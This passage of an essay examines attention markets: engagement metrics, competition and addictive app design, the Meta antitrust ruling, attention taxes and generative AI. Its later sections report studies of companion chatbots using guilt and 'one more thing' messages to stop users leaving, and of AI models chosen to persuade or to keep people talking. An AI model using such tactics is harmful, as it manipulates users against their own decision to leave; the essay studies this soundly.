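Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also at Meta, asked users how likely they were to return to the platform to view more posts like the one shown. Their paper, *Retentive Relevance*, found that adding a user's answer to a model that predicts who will come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Answers to "Was this video worth your time?" didn't improve the predictions. This suggests that whether people return to an app has little to do with whether they think a given video was worth their time, though one question about one video is a crude measure. In a 14-day trial, ranking partly by predicted intent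 to return raised sessions per user by only about 0.03%, while reports of bad content fell by 1.36%.

If Kleinberg's model is right, retention is a better objective than session length because users decide on reflection whether to open the app. But it is a coarse measure, since users in the example return to clips that give them a net value of 1 as reliably as to lessons that give them 5. Habit also makes retention a less reliable sign of what users want. Over 70% of participants in the addiction experiment said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up, which probably involves little reflection.

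Some companies measure what happens away from the screen. A commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that the dating app Hinge asks users how their dates went. That works because people use the app for something that happens outside it. It is harder to name an equivalent measure for a feed that people open to pass the time.

Users can also control the ranking themselves. X and Instagram offer chronological feeds, and the social network Bluesky lets users subscribe to rankings made by other people. Capozza and colleagues report that few users switch voluntarily, but people choose differently when prompted. In a field experiment on Facebook, asking users to choose again which pages to follow reduced the political slant of the news they saw, and the effect lasted. Letting readers customise stories in the news app made them more satisfied, but they didn't read more. An advertising-funded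 company would gain nothing directly from that added satisfaction, so whether it offered customisation would depend partly on pressure from competitors.

### When engagement is a good enough guide

Engagement is a tolerable proxy for what users want when people choose an item deliberately, can judge it afterwards and can easily go elsewhere next time. Choosing a film on Netflix nearly meets these conditions. The proxy fails when each item leads to the next before the viewer has decided to continue, when poor quality is hard to recognise even afterwards, or when people stay mainly because everyone else does. A feed of short videos from strangers, watched in bed, can have all of these problems.

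Many features fall in between, and Allcott and colleagues sort them by what people would choose in advance. Entertaining and addictive features both increase the time people spend, but people choosing in advance would want more of the first and less of the second. A platform could test autoplay by asking randomly chosen users each morning whether they want it on that evening. If most say yes, the extra viewing is probably what they want. If many say no, and watch much less with it off, the platform has been mistaking impulsive viewing for what they want.

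## Does competition for attention protect users?

A platform may know that its users would rather stop at 11 p.m. and still have no reason to help them. In most markets, competition gives companies a reason to serve customers well, because customers who get a bad deal go elsewhere. Free apps take users' time instead of their money, so a bad deal is one that wastes their time. Suppose a company shows 10 minutes of advertisements with every 50 minutes of video, then raises that to 25. The same videos now take 75 minutes instead of 60. Users with no alternative may put up with this or watch a little less. If they have a similar app on the same phone, they can switch to it, and the company can lose the whole hour.

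*Attention Rivalry Among Online Platforms* extends this argument to very different products. A game and a news site both obtain attention and sell it to advertisers, so each puts competitive pressure on the other. Rosenquist, Scott Morton and Weinstein (2022), in *Addictive Technology and Its Implications for Antitrust Enforcement*, are much more critical of these products, which they regard as addictive and harmful in excess. They too argue that antitrust enforcement and lower barriers to entry could help users by increasing competition. This requires that users have real alternatives and that companies find it profitable to attract them by treating them better.

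### Meta's rivals in court

A US court recently examined whether users have alternatives to Meta's apps. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta in December 2020, arguing that it had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. Under that definition, Snapchat was Meta's main rival, and TikTok and YouTube were not competitors.

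Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. He found that posts from friends took up only 17% of Americans' time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram. Much of the rest went to algorithmically recommended short videos, which TikTok and YouTube also offer. He also noted that people spent more time on other apps when India banned TikTok in 2020, when Facebook and Instagram went down for several hours in October 2021, and when TikTok briefly shut down in the United States in January 2025. When Meta's experts paid people to use its apps less, much of the freed time went to other apps, as in the experiments described earlier. Adding TikTok to the market was enough to defeat the FTC's claim. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

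The FTC had to show that Meta holds a monopoly now, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the company held one when it bought Instagram. The evidence from outages is also limited, because where people go when an app is down for a few hours doesn't show whether they would leave it over a few more advertisements.

Evidence that users switch apps has another problem, which antitrust lawyers know from a 1956 case about cellophane. A company with market power raises its price until customers are close to leaving, and at that point many other products look like good substitutes. Similarly, if an app is already so irritating that users are close to giving up on it, they will switch readily whether or not the company faces healthy competition. Still, the Meta ruling makes it hard to argue that the company's users have nowhere else to go.

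### How rivals can make apps worse

Having alternatives protects users only if companies compete by offering something better. In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) model companies that can also compete by making their apps harder to put down.

In Ichihashi and Kim's model, platforms charge nothing and earn more the more attention they get. Each platform first chooses how addictive to make its app. The user sees these choices, decides which apps to join, and divides a limited amount of attention among them. A more addictive app is defined as one that gives the user less benefit from joining but more from each extra minute of use. Ichihashi and Kim suggest habit as one reason this could happen. If yesterday's use sets the level at which today's use starts to feel rewarding, people need more of the app to get the same satisfaction.

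In their numerical example, a user who gives an app an amount of attention a gets

1 − e^−(a−d)

from it, where d is the app's addictiveness, and every unit of attention costs the user 0.5. The benefit is zero at a = d, so d works like an entry toll: the user has to put in that much attention before the app is worth anything. A user with plenty of attention would choose to give a single non-addictive app about 0.69 units.

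The table shows what happens to someone with less attention than that and to someone with more. It compares a single app, two competing apps, and two apps that a common owner offers only as a bundle.

| Attention available | Apps | Addictiveness of each | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | One | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | Two rivals | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | Two with one owner | 0 | 0.22 |
| 1.2 | One | 0.31 | 0 |
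| 1.2 | Two rivals | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 1.2 | Two with one owner | 0 | 0.30 |

A user with 0.6 units of attention would give all of it to a single harmless app, so its owner gains nothing by making it addictive. When two apps compete, each owner can gain by making its app slightly more addictive, because that draws attention from the other. Both owners do this, and each app ends up with the 0.3 units it would have had if neither had done so. The user is worse off with the two apps than with one.

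If the user has 1.2 units of attention, a single harmless app would leave some of it unused. Its owner makes the app more addictive to capture more of it, and stops only when the user is about to leave. A competitor helps because the user can drop the worse app and keep the other, so both companies hold back.

Users do best under the common owner in both cases, which weakens the case for splitting up Meta to make its apps less addictive. Two harmless apps could fill about 1.39 units of attention, more than this user has, so the owner has no reason to try to increase the time spent on them. If the user has more attention than that, the owner also makes the apps addictive. Ichihashi and Kim prove that when users have enough attention, rivals are at least as good for them as a common owner.

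The result therefore depends on whether addictive design increases the total time people spend on apps or only moves it between them. The deactivation experiments suggest it only moves time, since most of the time people took from one app went to others on the same phone. But those experiments lasted only weeks, and in the American diaries, time on games and computers has grown over a decade, so the total isn't fixed.

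Several other assumptions matter. People must be able to use many apps at once, which they plainly do. If they could join only one, competition would drive addictiveness to zero, because a company could win users only by being worth joining. The model also has one representative user, who foresees how each app will affect them, and it leaves out friends. Finally, it assumes that the common owner and the single company choose the version that is better for the user when they gain nothing from addictiveness. If they chose the worst version, competition would help even when attention was scarce. The model doesn't need this assumption if addictive features cost money to build, which seems realistic.

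The most important assumption is that addictiveness makes an app worse. Companies can also hold attention with better films or better matching, as Netflix seems to do. In a version of Ichihashi and Kim's model where the features that hold attention also make an app more worth joining, competition always improves quality. Real companies compete through both addictiveness and quality at once.

### Crowding out what takes time

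Even harmless entrants can hurt users if some activities benefit people only with sustained attention. Akerlof, Carvalho, Holden and MacMillan (2026) model this in an unpublished manuscript, which Capozza and colleagues summarise in their review. In their model, firms invest in attracting attention, and each new entrant breaks up some of the attention people would otherwise give to goods that need sustained use. Shallow content can then crowd out deeper content, and people can become worse off as it gets cheaper to enter the market.

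For example, suppose someone has a free hour in the evening and a novel that is worth reading only in stretches of at least 30 minutes. Each app on their phone takes five minutes of that hour. Five apps leave 35 minutes, which is enough to read, but seven leave only 25, which is too little. The owner of the seventh app earns advertising revenue from five minutes of use and bears none of the reader's loss. If enough readers stop reading novels, fewer people write them.

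The argument holds only if people cannot protect a block of time. Anyone who switches their phone off for half an hour can still read a novel, however many apps there are. The phone-blocking trial suggests that this helps concentration, but that most people find it hard to sustain.

Creators compete for attention, as platforms do. *Attention Markets, Reward Curvature, and the Case for De-Weaponizing the Information Sphere*, a conceptual note, describes attention markets as tournaments. A post that does slightly better in its first hour is shown to more people, which produces more reactions and still more reach. Because a small lead matters so much, creators put great effort into whatever gives them an edge, including provocation. Much of this effort only moves a limited amount of attention from one creator to another.

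In a study of Chinese video streaming, a limit on rewards seems to have changed how platforms competed. Platforms had been bidding against one another for a few popular stars. After China capped actors' pay in 2018, platforms relied less on stars who drew traffic for advertisers and competed more for subscribers through the quality of their programmes. These results come from an estimated model of the industry, and a cap on actors' pay would not translate easily to the millions of unpaid people who post on social media.

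The note also has an argument in favour of competition. If users spread out over many platforms, a post can't go viral everywhere, so the most successful posts earn a smaller reward. This seems to conflict with Ichihashi and Kim's finding that platforms are more likely to choose addictive designs when they have more rivals. Both could be true, since the first concerns what creators post and the second concerns how companies build their apps.

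### Advertising or subscriptions

Companies that sell subscriptions have less reason to get people to spend more time on their products. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, platforms that charge a fixed fee instead of selling attention make their services not addictive at all, but users are not always better off because they have to pay the fee.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, apply similar reasoning to what a feed shows. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a calm feed holds a user for 30 hours a month and an angry one for 45, and each hour earns ten cents from advertisers. The user would pay $10 a month for the calm feed but only $8 for the angry one, because it makes them miserable. An advertising-funded platform earns $3 from the calm feed and $4.50 from the angry one, so it chooses the angry feed.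 A platform that charges for access earns more from the calm one. The example relies on two conditions from the model, that harmful content makes people spend longer on the platform and that it makes them value the platform less.

The subscription result holds only if users don't care how much other people use the platform. In an online appendix, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues let each person's benefit depend on everyone's total use, which changes the subscription result but not the advertising one. Presumably a subscription platform could then also gain from content that keeps other people active, since an active platform is worth more to each subscriber.

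A field experiment supports the first condition. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues randomly hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The 742 participants had installed a browser extension, according to ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025). People who saw less toxicity spent less time on the platforms, saw fewer advertisements and posted less toxic content. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxicity makes people curious. A platform that hid toxic posts would therefore probably lose revenue, and a competitor could gain some of it.

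American newspapers are a partial test of what happens when readers become a larger source of revenue than advertisers. According to Capozza and colleagues, newspapers earned an estimated $49 billion from advertisers in 2005 and $11 billion from readers. By 2022 advertising had fallen below $10 billion, while readers still paid about $11 billion. But newspapers still compete for clicks, because they find new subscribers through social media and news aggregators, which rank stories by engagement. In a 2026 survey across 48 markets, 77% of people had watched online news video in the past week, yet most still said they would rather read news than watch it. Capozza and colleagues take this as a sign that supply and platform rankings, more than demand, account for much of the shift to video.

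*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models competition between a larger and a smaller platform when some users don't take into account how harmful content affects them. The outcome that is best for users never emerges in this model. If people move away from the dominant platform, both platforms may show more harmful content. Reducing the share of users who overlook the harm makes both platforms show less harmful content, but can also increase the dominant platform's lead. Regulators who measured success by the size of the largest company could therefore mistake an improvement for a failure.

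### Staying because everyone else does

Competition protects users poorly when people stay on a platform because of its other users. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) describes research by Richard Holden and colleagues in which even people who dislike a platform end up joining. Popular people join first, and each new member makes it harder to stay away. The researchers compare this to parties that nobody wants to attend but everyone feels they must because others are going.

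In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) used real money to measure how more than 1,000 American college students valued four weeks of TikTok, starting with the case where everyone else stayed on the app. They found similar results for Instagram.

| What changes for four weeks | Average value of TikTok |
|---|---|
| Only this user would lose access | $55 |
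| Only this user would lose access, and fewer others on campus use it | $39 |
| Every user on campus would lose access | −$24 |
| Same, with students who don't use TikTok also counted | −$43 |

Relative to a campus without TikTok, the average student who uses the app values a campus where everyone uses it at −$24, meaning they would pay to have it switched off for everyone. They stay on the app because leaving while everyone else stays would be $55 worse, at −$79. Economists normally count that $55 as the benefit of the product, but here most of it seems to come from avoiding a loss that the product itself creates.

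Among Instagram users who would prefer that it didn't exist, 76% said they used it because they feared missing out. Other reasons included entertainment and addiction. The study used digital maps as a comparison because people use them as a tool and don't need their friends to be on them. In an earlier report of the study, 57% of Instagram users preferred a world without Instagram, while only 4% of digital map users preferred a world without digital maps.

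The students may not represent other users. They live close to their friends and could replace an app with talking in person, which someone whose family is abroad can't do. Students may also like the idea of a four-week break from TikTok but not of losing it permanently. Some students probably gave the answer they thought sounded wise, though the stakes should have discouraged this.

Evidence from outages overstates how easily one dissatisfied user can go elsewhere, because when an app goes down for everyone, friends and creators move to the alternatives together. In an experiment on the proposed US ban of TikTok, people valued other apps substantially more if everyone left TikTok than if only they did.

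A company in this position can raise demand without improving its product, by making life worse for people who don't use it. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of features that widen the gap between people with and without an account, which they think regulators should look at first. A competitor can copy or improve the feed, but it can't offer the people on the other app. Requiring platforms to let their users contact people on other platforms would weaken the trap, but Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026) find in *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* that such rules also involve trade-offs.

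### The law behind attention markets

If competition can push companies the wrong way, the rules they compete under matter more. Newman (2026), a law professor at the University of Memphis, argues in *Attention Capitalism* (*Stanford Law Review*) that American law helped build today's attention markets, which are usually seen as the inevitable result of technology and market forces. Newman reviews contract, property, privacy, tax and antitrust law and finds that they have steered business towards selling attention and let a few firms become very large.

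When video creators challenged YouTube's one-sided terms of service, courts upheld the terms, partly because they reasoned that Google was providing a free service. In the same opinions, the courts acknowledged that creators and Google were exchanging things of value. Meanwhile, antitrust regulators let Google buy YouTube without conditions, and later let it use its dominance in search to send people to YouTube. Creators therefore had little protection under their contracts and few comparable places to take their videos.

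Attention markets are large. Newman cites an estimate that American adults spent more than 700 billion hours in them in 2016. That is nearly eight hours a day each, so people must also have been doing something else for much of that time.

Newman proposes stronger antitrust enforcement, better privacy protection, hard limits on the extraction of attention, and taxes on companies that sell or buy it. He argues that law shaped the form the attention business took, and so could reshape it. Similar markets have grown up under very different laws. Parisian newspapers halved their price in 1836 by selling advertising space, as *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* notes, and a Chinese company built TikTok. These examples count against the idea that American law created the business, but Newman's claim is narrower, and it is hard to test without a country that applied the opposite rules.

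His remedies could also have opposite effects. If attention is scarce in Ichihashi and Kim's sense, antitrust enforcement that creates more rivals could make apps more addictive, while hard limits would help. In the numerical example with two competing apps, a curfew that cuts the available attention from 1.2 units to 0.6 raises the user's benefit from 0.05 to 0.11, because both apps become less addictive. But hard limits would face a constitutional challenge in the United States. Most speech aims to capture attention, and a court would ask why a gripping video counts as extraction when a gripping novel does not.

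### A tax on captured attention

*No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* proposes a Pigouvian tax on captured attention. A Pigouvian tax charges companies for an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. A factory taxed on each tonne of smoke, for example, has a reason to produce less of it and can choose the cheapest way to do so. A tax on captured attention would similarly give companies a reason to redesign their apps while leaving people free to use any app they liked.

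The proposal treats attention as a commons, like a pasture that each herder has a reason to overgraze. Ichihashi and Kim see the resemblance but point out that users, unlike a pasture, can refuse to join an app, which sometimes restrains companies.

Companies' response would depend on the form of the tax. In Ichihashi and Kim's basic model, platforms would earn less under a flat tax per minute but would be just as addictive, as long as the tax was lower than the advertising revenue per minute, because each extra minute would still be profitable. If addictive features cost money to develop, companies would spend less on them because the tax would lower the return. A rate that rose with each user's daily time would work better, because it could make a user's third hour unprofitable without affecting the first. Companies might also fit more advertisements into each minute, which would leave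 users spending less time on the platform but having a worse experience while there.

A Pigouvian tax is also difficult to set at the right rate, which should match the harm. Most of the measured harm from overuse falls on the users themselves, so it isn't strictly an externality. Allcott and colleagues' estimate of 27 cents for each hour of overuse, described earlier, is eight to nine cents when averaged over all hours of use. A flat tax would also fall on the 42% of participants who didn't want to change how they used their phones. The collective trap gives the tax a sounder basis, because there the harm falls on others, including people who have no account. But no one has yet turned the students' valuations into a tax rate per minute.

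Supporters of the tax answer that waiting for exact figures is unreasonable. They cite James Williams, a writer on technology ethics, who compared it to demanding proof that an advancing army has bullets in its guns. That is a good argument for acting, but it doesn't help a finance ministry decide whether the tax should be one cent or fifty.

Companies could also pass the tax on to users through subscription fees. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* itself notes that people increasingly have to pay to get their attention back, and that poorer people are at greater risk of compulsive use. If the tax led companies to offer a calm paid version and a free one full of advertisements, it would widen this gap between richer and poorer people.

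Governments could regulate design without setting a price on attention. One option the paper lists is to switch infinite scrolling off by default and let users turn it back on. A single company that did this might lose users' time to its competitors, but a rule that covered every app would remove that risk. Some companies might welcome such a rule, since Ichihashi and Kim show that when addictive features are expensive enough to develop, platforms earn more if all of them accept a common limit, because they no longer spend money taking attention from one another.

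## Will generative AI capture much more attention?

Rules against infinite scrolling suit today's feeds, which mostly rank material that other people have made. Generative AI can also make material for each individual. Capozza and colleagues distinguish three things a company can personalise: the selection of items a person sees, their presentation, such as the headline or picture, and their content. Recommender systems handle the selection. Language models can tailor the presentation and content at low cost, so a news site could rewrite the same story for every reader.

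Google and Facebook could only rank what already existed, according to *From Attention Merchants to Intention Architects*, a Shorenstein Center essay on where the shift to chatbots might lead. A chatbot goes further because it responds to what the user has just written and can remember earlier conversations.

### What generation adds to ranking

Suppose the appeal of short videos to one viewer follows a bell curve. The best of a thousand videos is then about 3.2 standard deviations more appealing than the average one, the best of a million about 4.9 and the best of a billion about 6.1. A video generated for that viewer could be more appealing than any existing one, but a large platform already has very appealing videos, and going from a million videos to a billion improves the best by only about 1.2 standard deviations. The system also has to find the best video to achieve that gain, and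 generating more candidates doesn't make its predictions of what the viewer will like more accurate.

Generation should therefore increase attention most where little suitable content already exists, as in conversation, where each message needs a new reply. Conversation also gives the system better information, because users say what they want, while a feed has to infer it from pauses and swipes. Rewriting news seems to increase attention less. In the news-app experiment described earlier, readers who could customise stories were more satisfied but didn't read more.

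### Time spent with chatbots

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that people spend about four times as long with them as with assistants such as ChatGPT. But many companion apps lose a large share of their users over time, even though their sessions are as long as those of gaming platforms, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025).

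Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 adults. They randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice with more emotional expression) and to one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal, or on any topic they liked). Participants were supposed to chat for at least five minutes a day, and those who completed the study received $100, according to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

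Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, roughly what the instructions asked of them, and this barely changed over the four weeks. If people found it hard to stop talking to ChatGPT, their daily time should have risen. The text group averaged 4.4 minutes, the neutral-voice group 5.6 and the engaging-voice group 6.2, so the engaging voice added only 36 seconds a day compared with the neutral one. However, participants had to talk about set topics in two of the three types of conversation, and they talked longest when they could choose the topic.

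Loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time spent with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could reflect the season. Participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, so someone whose month was going badly might have talked to ChatGPT more because of it.

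*Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of active companion users, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Heavier users did have smaller social networks, which could be a cause or a result of their chatbot use.

A few people use generative AI far more than average. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the lightest user spent one minute a day and the heaviest nearly 28, more than five times the average. Any harm from displacement would probably fall on a small group of heavy users, and a trial with a five-minute daily task is badly suited to studying them.

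### When the user says goodbye

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can reply when a person decides to leave. De Freitas and colleagues tested how six companion apps respond. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then wrote a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers then classified the replies. Emotional appeals included guilt ("You're leaving already?"), hints of something the user would miss, and role-play in which the chatbot physically stopped the user from going.

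| App | Showed advertisements | Farewells met with an emotional appeal |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | 31% |
| Character.ai | No | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose. These appeals affect only conversations in which the user says goodbye. In the three sets of real conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, 11.5% to 23% contained a farewell. If farewells were as common on the five apps, about 4 to 9% of conversations would include an appeal. The share would be higher among the most engaged users, who say goodbye more often.

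To measure the effect of the appeals, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants who received a plain farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those who read "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. The other appeals held people for 42 to 63 seconds. The paper's headline figure is up to 14 times more engagement, but the largest gain in time was 82 seconds.

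Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, while anger led people to send more messages in response to the other appeals. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Engagement rose even though users were trying to leave. Among 250 participants who kept writing, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely, as they might to a person.

In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and to criticise it to others, which limits how much a company can profit from them. If a user chats for 20 minutes a day and says goodbye once, the most effective message adds 82 seconds, or nearly 7%. An app that sent it every day would therefore lose total chatting time if it drove away more than about 6% of its users. The effect would probably also fade, since users have to find the "one more thing" worth hearing at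 least occasionally.

### Persuasion takes reading time

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on whether AI can sway people. In them, 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Conversations with two of the models changed opinions 41% and 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model did. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still receive their fixed fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

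In one method from the study, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect of open-source models but only about 0.6 to that of models that large companies had already refined. The refined models' replies may vary less, which would leave the second model less to choose from. A company could train a similar model to predict which reply would keep someone talking.

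Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models each participant's starting opinion and reasons, or trained them on data that also included age, gender and party. This added 0.4 points on average and never more than one, while instructing a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3. The result is evidence against large gains from personal data, though people's tastes in music or jokes may vary more than what persuades them about politics.

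A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. The AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

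The AI's advantage seems to come from how fast it writes. It replied almost at once with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Over a typical conversation, the unrestricted AI produced about 1,900 words, which take roughly eight minutes to read. A more persuasive AI therefore requires more of a person's attention.

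The effects also faded over the next five to ten months, with the AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. The extra donations had no detectable effect on a new decision about 4.5 months later. Hackenburg and colleagues think that exposure may matter more than skill in mass persuasion, and that conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes are hard to reproduce outside a paid study. To have a lasting influence, a persuasive AI would have to get people's time repeatedly.

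### Half the uploads, few of the listeners

On the streaming service Deezer, AI is adding many tracks to an already plentiful supply of music, but they attract little listening. Wendel (2026), writing for the company in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which make up more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks draw only 1 to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, typically in an attempt to collect royalties. At that rate, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

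This is not a fair test of demand, because Deezer keeps the tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Deezer also sells its detection software, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem. But the figures show that a platform that controls the ranking can prevent a large increase in uploads from causing a similar increase in listening.

AI music gets through more easily on other services. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from competitors in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Yet 74% of streaming users in a separate eight-country survey thought they had none. The 57% figure doesn't necessarily mean that people listen to much AI music. If AI tracks were spread at random among these listeners, the average person would have fewer than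 one. The true average is probably higher, since some people collect them, but it could still be tiny compared with a library of several hundred songs.

Listeners are curious about AI music but don't seem to want much of it. In the same survey, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to a fully AI-generated track at least once out of curiosity, down from 66% a year earlier, and 41% would like to filter such music out. Few could do this by ear, since 97% of respondents in Deezer's 2025 survey failed to tell two AI songs from a human one. Deezer plans to add a switch that removes AI music from search results by the end of 2026.

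### AI-made video feeds

Video feeds of AI-made clips have had a difficult start. Meta had opened one, Vibes, by October 2025, when Dorn reviewed it in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed* (2025). OpenAI announced a similar app, Sora, on 30 September 2025 in *Sora 2 is here*. Sora reached the top of Apple's App Store, but its downloads then kept falling while it used huge amounts of computing power, according to 腾讯科技's *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了*, a Chinese report on failed AI apps. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app, which was gone by 26 April. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the company has since considered bringing it back.

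While OpenAI was building Sora, its chief executive, Sam Altman, made himself use TikTok to learn how it worked. He said he got "addicted", and he deleted it after scrolling for three hours one Saturday, according to *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026). The ranked videos that held his attention were made mostly by people.

Falling downloads suggest that the novelty wore off, but cost was a separate problem. If an hour of viewing earns ten cents from advertisers, as in an earlier example, and each video lasts 15 seconds, then each of the 240 videos earns about 0.04 cents. A video generated for one viewer has to cost less than that, but a video watched by a thousand people can cost up to 42 cents. A company can therefore afford to generate popular videos long before it can afford to generate a new one for every viewer. An ordinary feed avoids the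 generation cost because users upload the videos at their own expense.

Text is much cheaper to generate, but that hasn't guaranteed success either. In November 2025, two Chinese companies shut down companion apps with more than six million and three million downloads, according to 象先志 (2026), in *AI这一年，倒下的APP们*. Worldwide downloads of generative AI apps still doubled to 3.8 billion that year, so the closures don't mean that people were losing interest in the technology.

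### When cheap content congests attention

AI-made content could cost people attention even if they never choose it, because they have to search through it. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, include this cost in a model of a market for digital goods. The value of a product to a consumer is

U = θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD)

where q is the product's quality, θ is how much the consumer cares about quality, p is the price and D is the amount of AI-made content in the market. The last term is the cost of finding things among the noise. It rises with D, and β sets how much the noise bothers people, while η only sets the scale.

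With η = 1 and no AI content, a reader with θ = 1 who buys human-made work of quality 5 at a price of 2 gains 3. If β = 1, the gain falls to 0.6 at D = 10 and slightly below zero at D = 20, so the reader gives up looking even though the work's quality hasn't changed. If β = 0.5, the gain is still about 1.5 at D = 20.

Cheaper generation also lowers prices, which benefits consumers who don't mind average quality. Zhang and Zhang find that when β is low, total welfare keeps rising as AI content spreads. At intermediate values it rises and then falls, and at high values it falls sharply. They also find that producers of middling quality disappear. In the model, AI's quality is capped, and people who could do only slightly better can't charge enough to cover their costs.

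The Deezer figures show a weakness in the model. Its search cost depends on all the AI content in the market, including tracks that nobody encounters, but on a platform that filters well, only the amount that gets through matters. The simulations are also limited as a forecast. Zhang and Zhang tuned them so that some human creators survive and others don't, so the survival of some is an assumption rather than a finding.

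Zhang and Zhang propose a tax on the volume of AI content. If filtering works, making platforms responsible for what they recommend would be more direct, since a song that nobody hears does little harm. Filtering could also become cheaper. Capozza and colleagues point out that language models can score an article's reliability or informativeness for almost nothing, so a platform could use them to rank content by quality. But an advertising-funded platform has little reason to filter out AI content that keeps people watching.

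### Steep gains or saturation?

One forecast is that AI will capture much more of people's time as it gets better at adapting to each person. A system can write several replies, choose the one most likely to keep the user talking, and learn from the result. It can do this by voice while the user is driving or cooking and cannot look at a feed. Use is also still growing quickly. In the Deezer survey reported by Wendel, 25% of respondents used AI every day in 2026, up seven percentage points from a year before.

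The rival forecast is that little attention is left to capture. Television, games and leisure computer use already fill nearly two-thirds of Americans' leisure, which leaves little room for a new medium unless it replaces an old one. Improvements to ranking now bring small gains. *Meta used AI to make your Instagram feed harder to quit* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports Meta's claim that better recommendations have increased the time people spend on Instagram. But Meta's largest update yet to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos, raised the number of sessions by only 0.15%, according to TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram*. Meta would need about 64 updates of that size to raise sessions by 10%.

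Even in a fixed day, AI would keep gaining hours if it could keep doubling how much people value an hour with it. In the time-budget formula used earlier, doubling the feed's weight raised its time from 3 hours a day to 5.3, and doubling it again would raise it to 8.7. Whether AI can do this is still an open question, but the evidence so far is that it can't for songs and short videos, where AI-generated work competes with an enormous stock of human work that platforms already rank well.

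The evidence on conversation is thinner. The month-long trial found no growth in use, but its participants had a daily task and most had never used a companion. The long sessions on companion apps come from people who chose to use those apps. It seems likely that chatbots will take most of their time from television and other apps at first, as new apps do, while a minority of users spend hours on them that would have gone to friends or sleep. A long-term trial that randomly gave some people access to a companion and measured their sleep and time with others would be a much better guide than total hours.

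### Who pays for the conversation

Another hour of scrolling costs a platform very little, while a chatbot needs computing power for every reply. A chatbot company's incentive to keep people chatting therefore depends on how it earns money. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each hour of chat costs the company 25 cents. The company earns $15 from someone who chats for 20 hours a month and loses $5 on someone who chats for 100, so it wants subscribers who renew but don't chat too much. If the company instead earns 40 cents an hour from advertisements, it makes 15 cents from each hour of chat, or $3 from the person who chats for 20 hours and $15 from the one who chats for 100.

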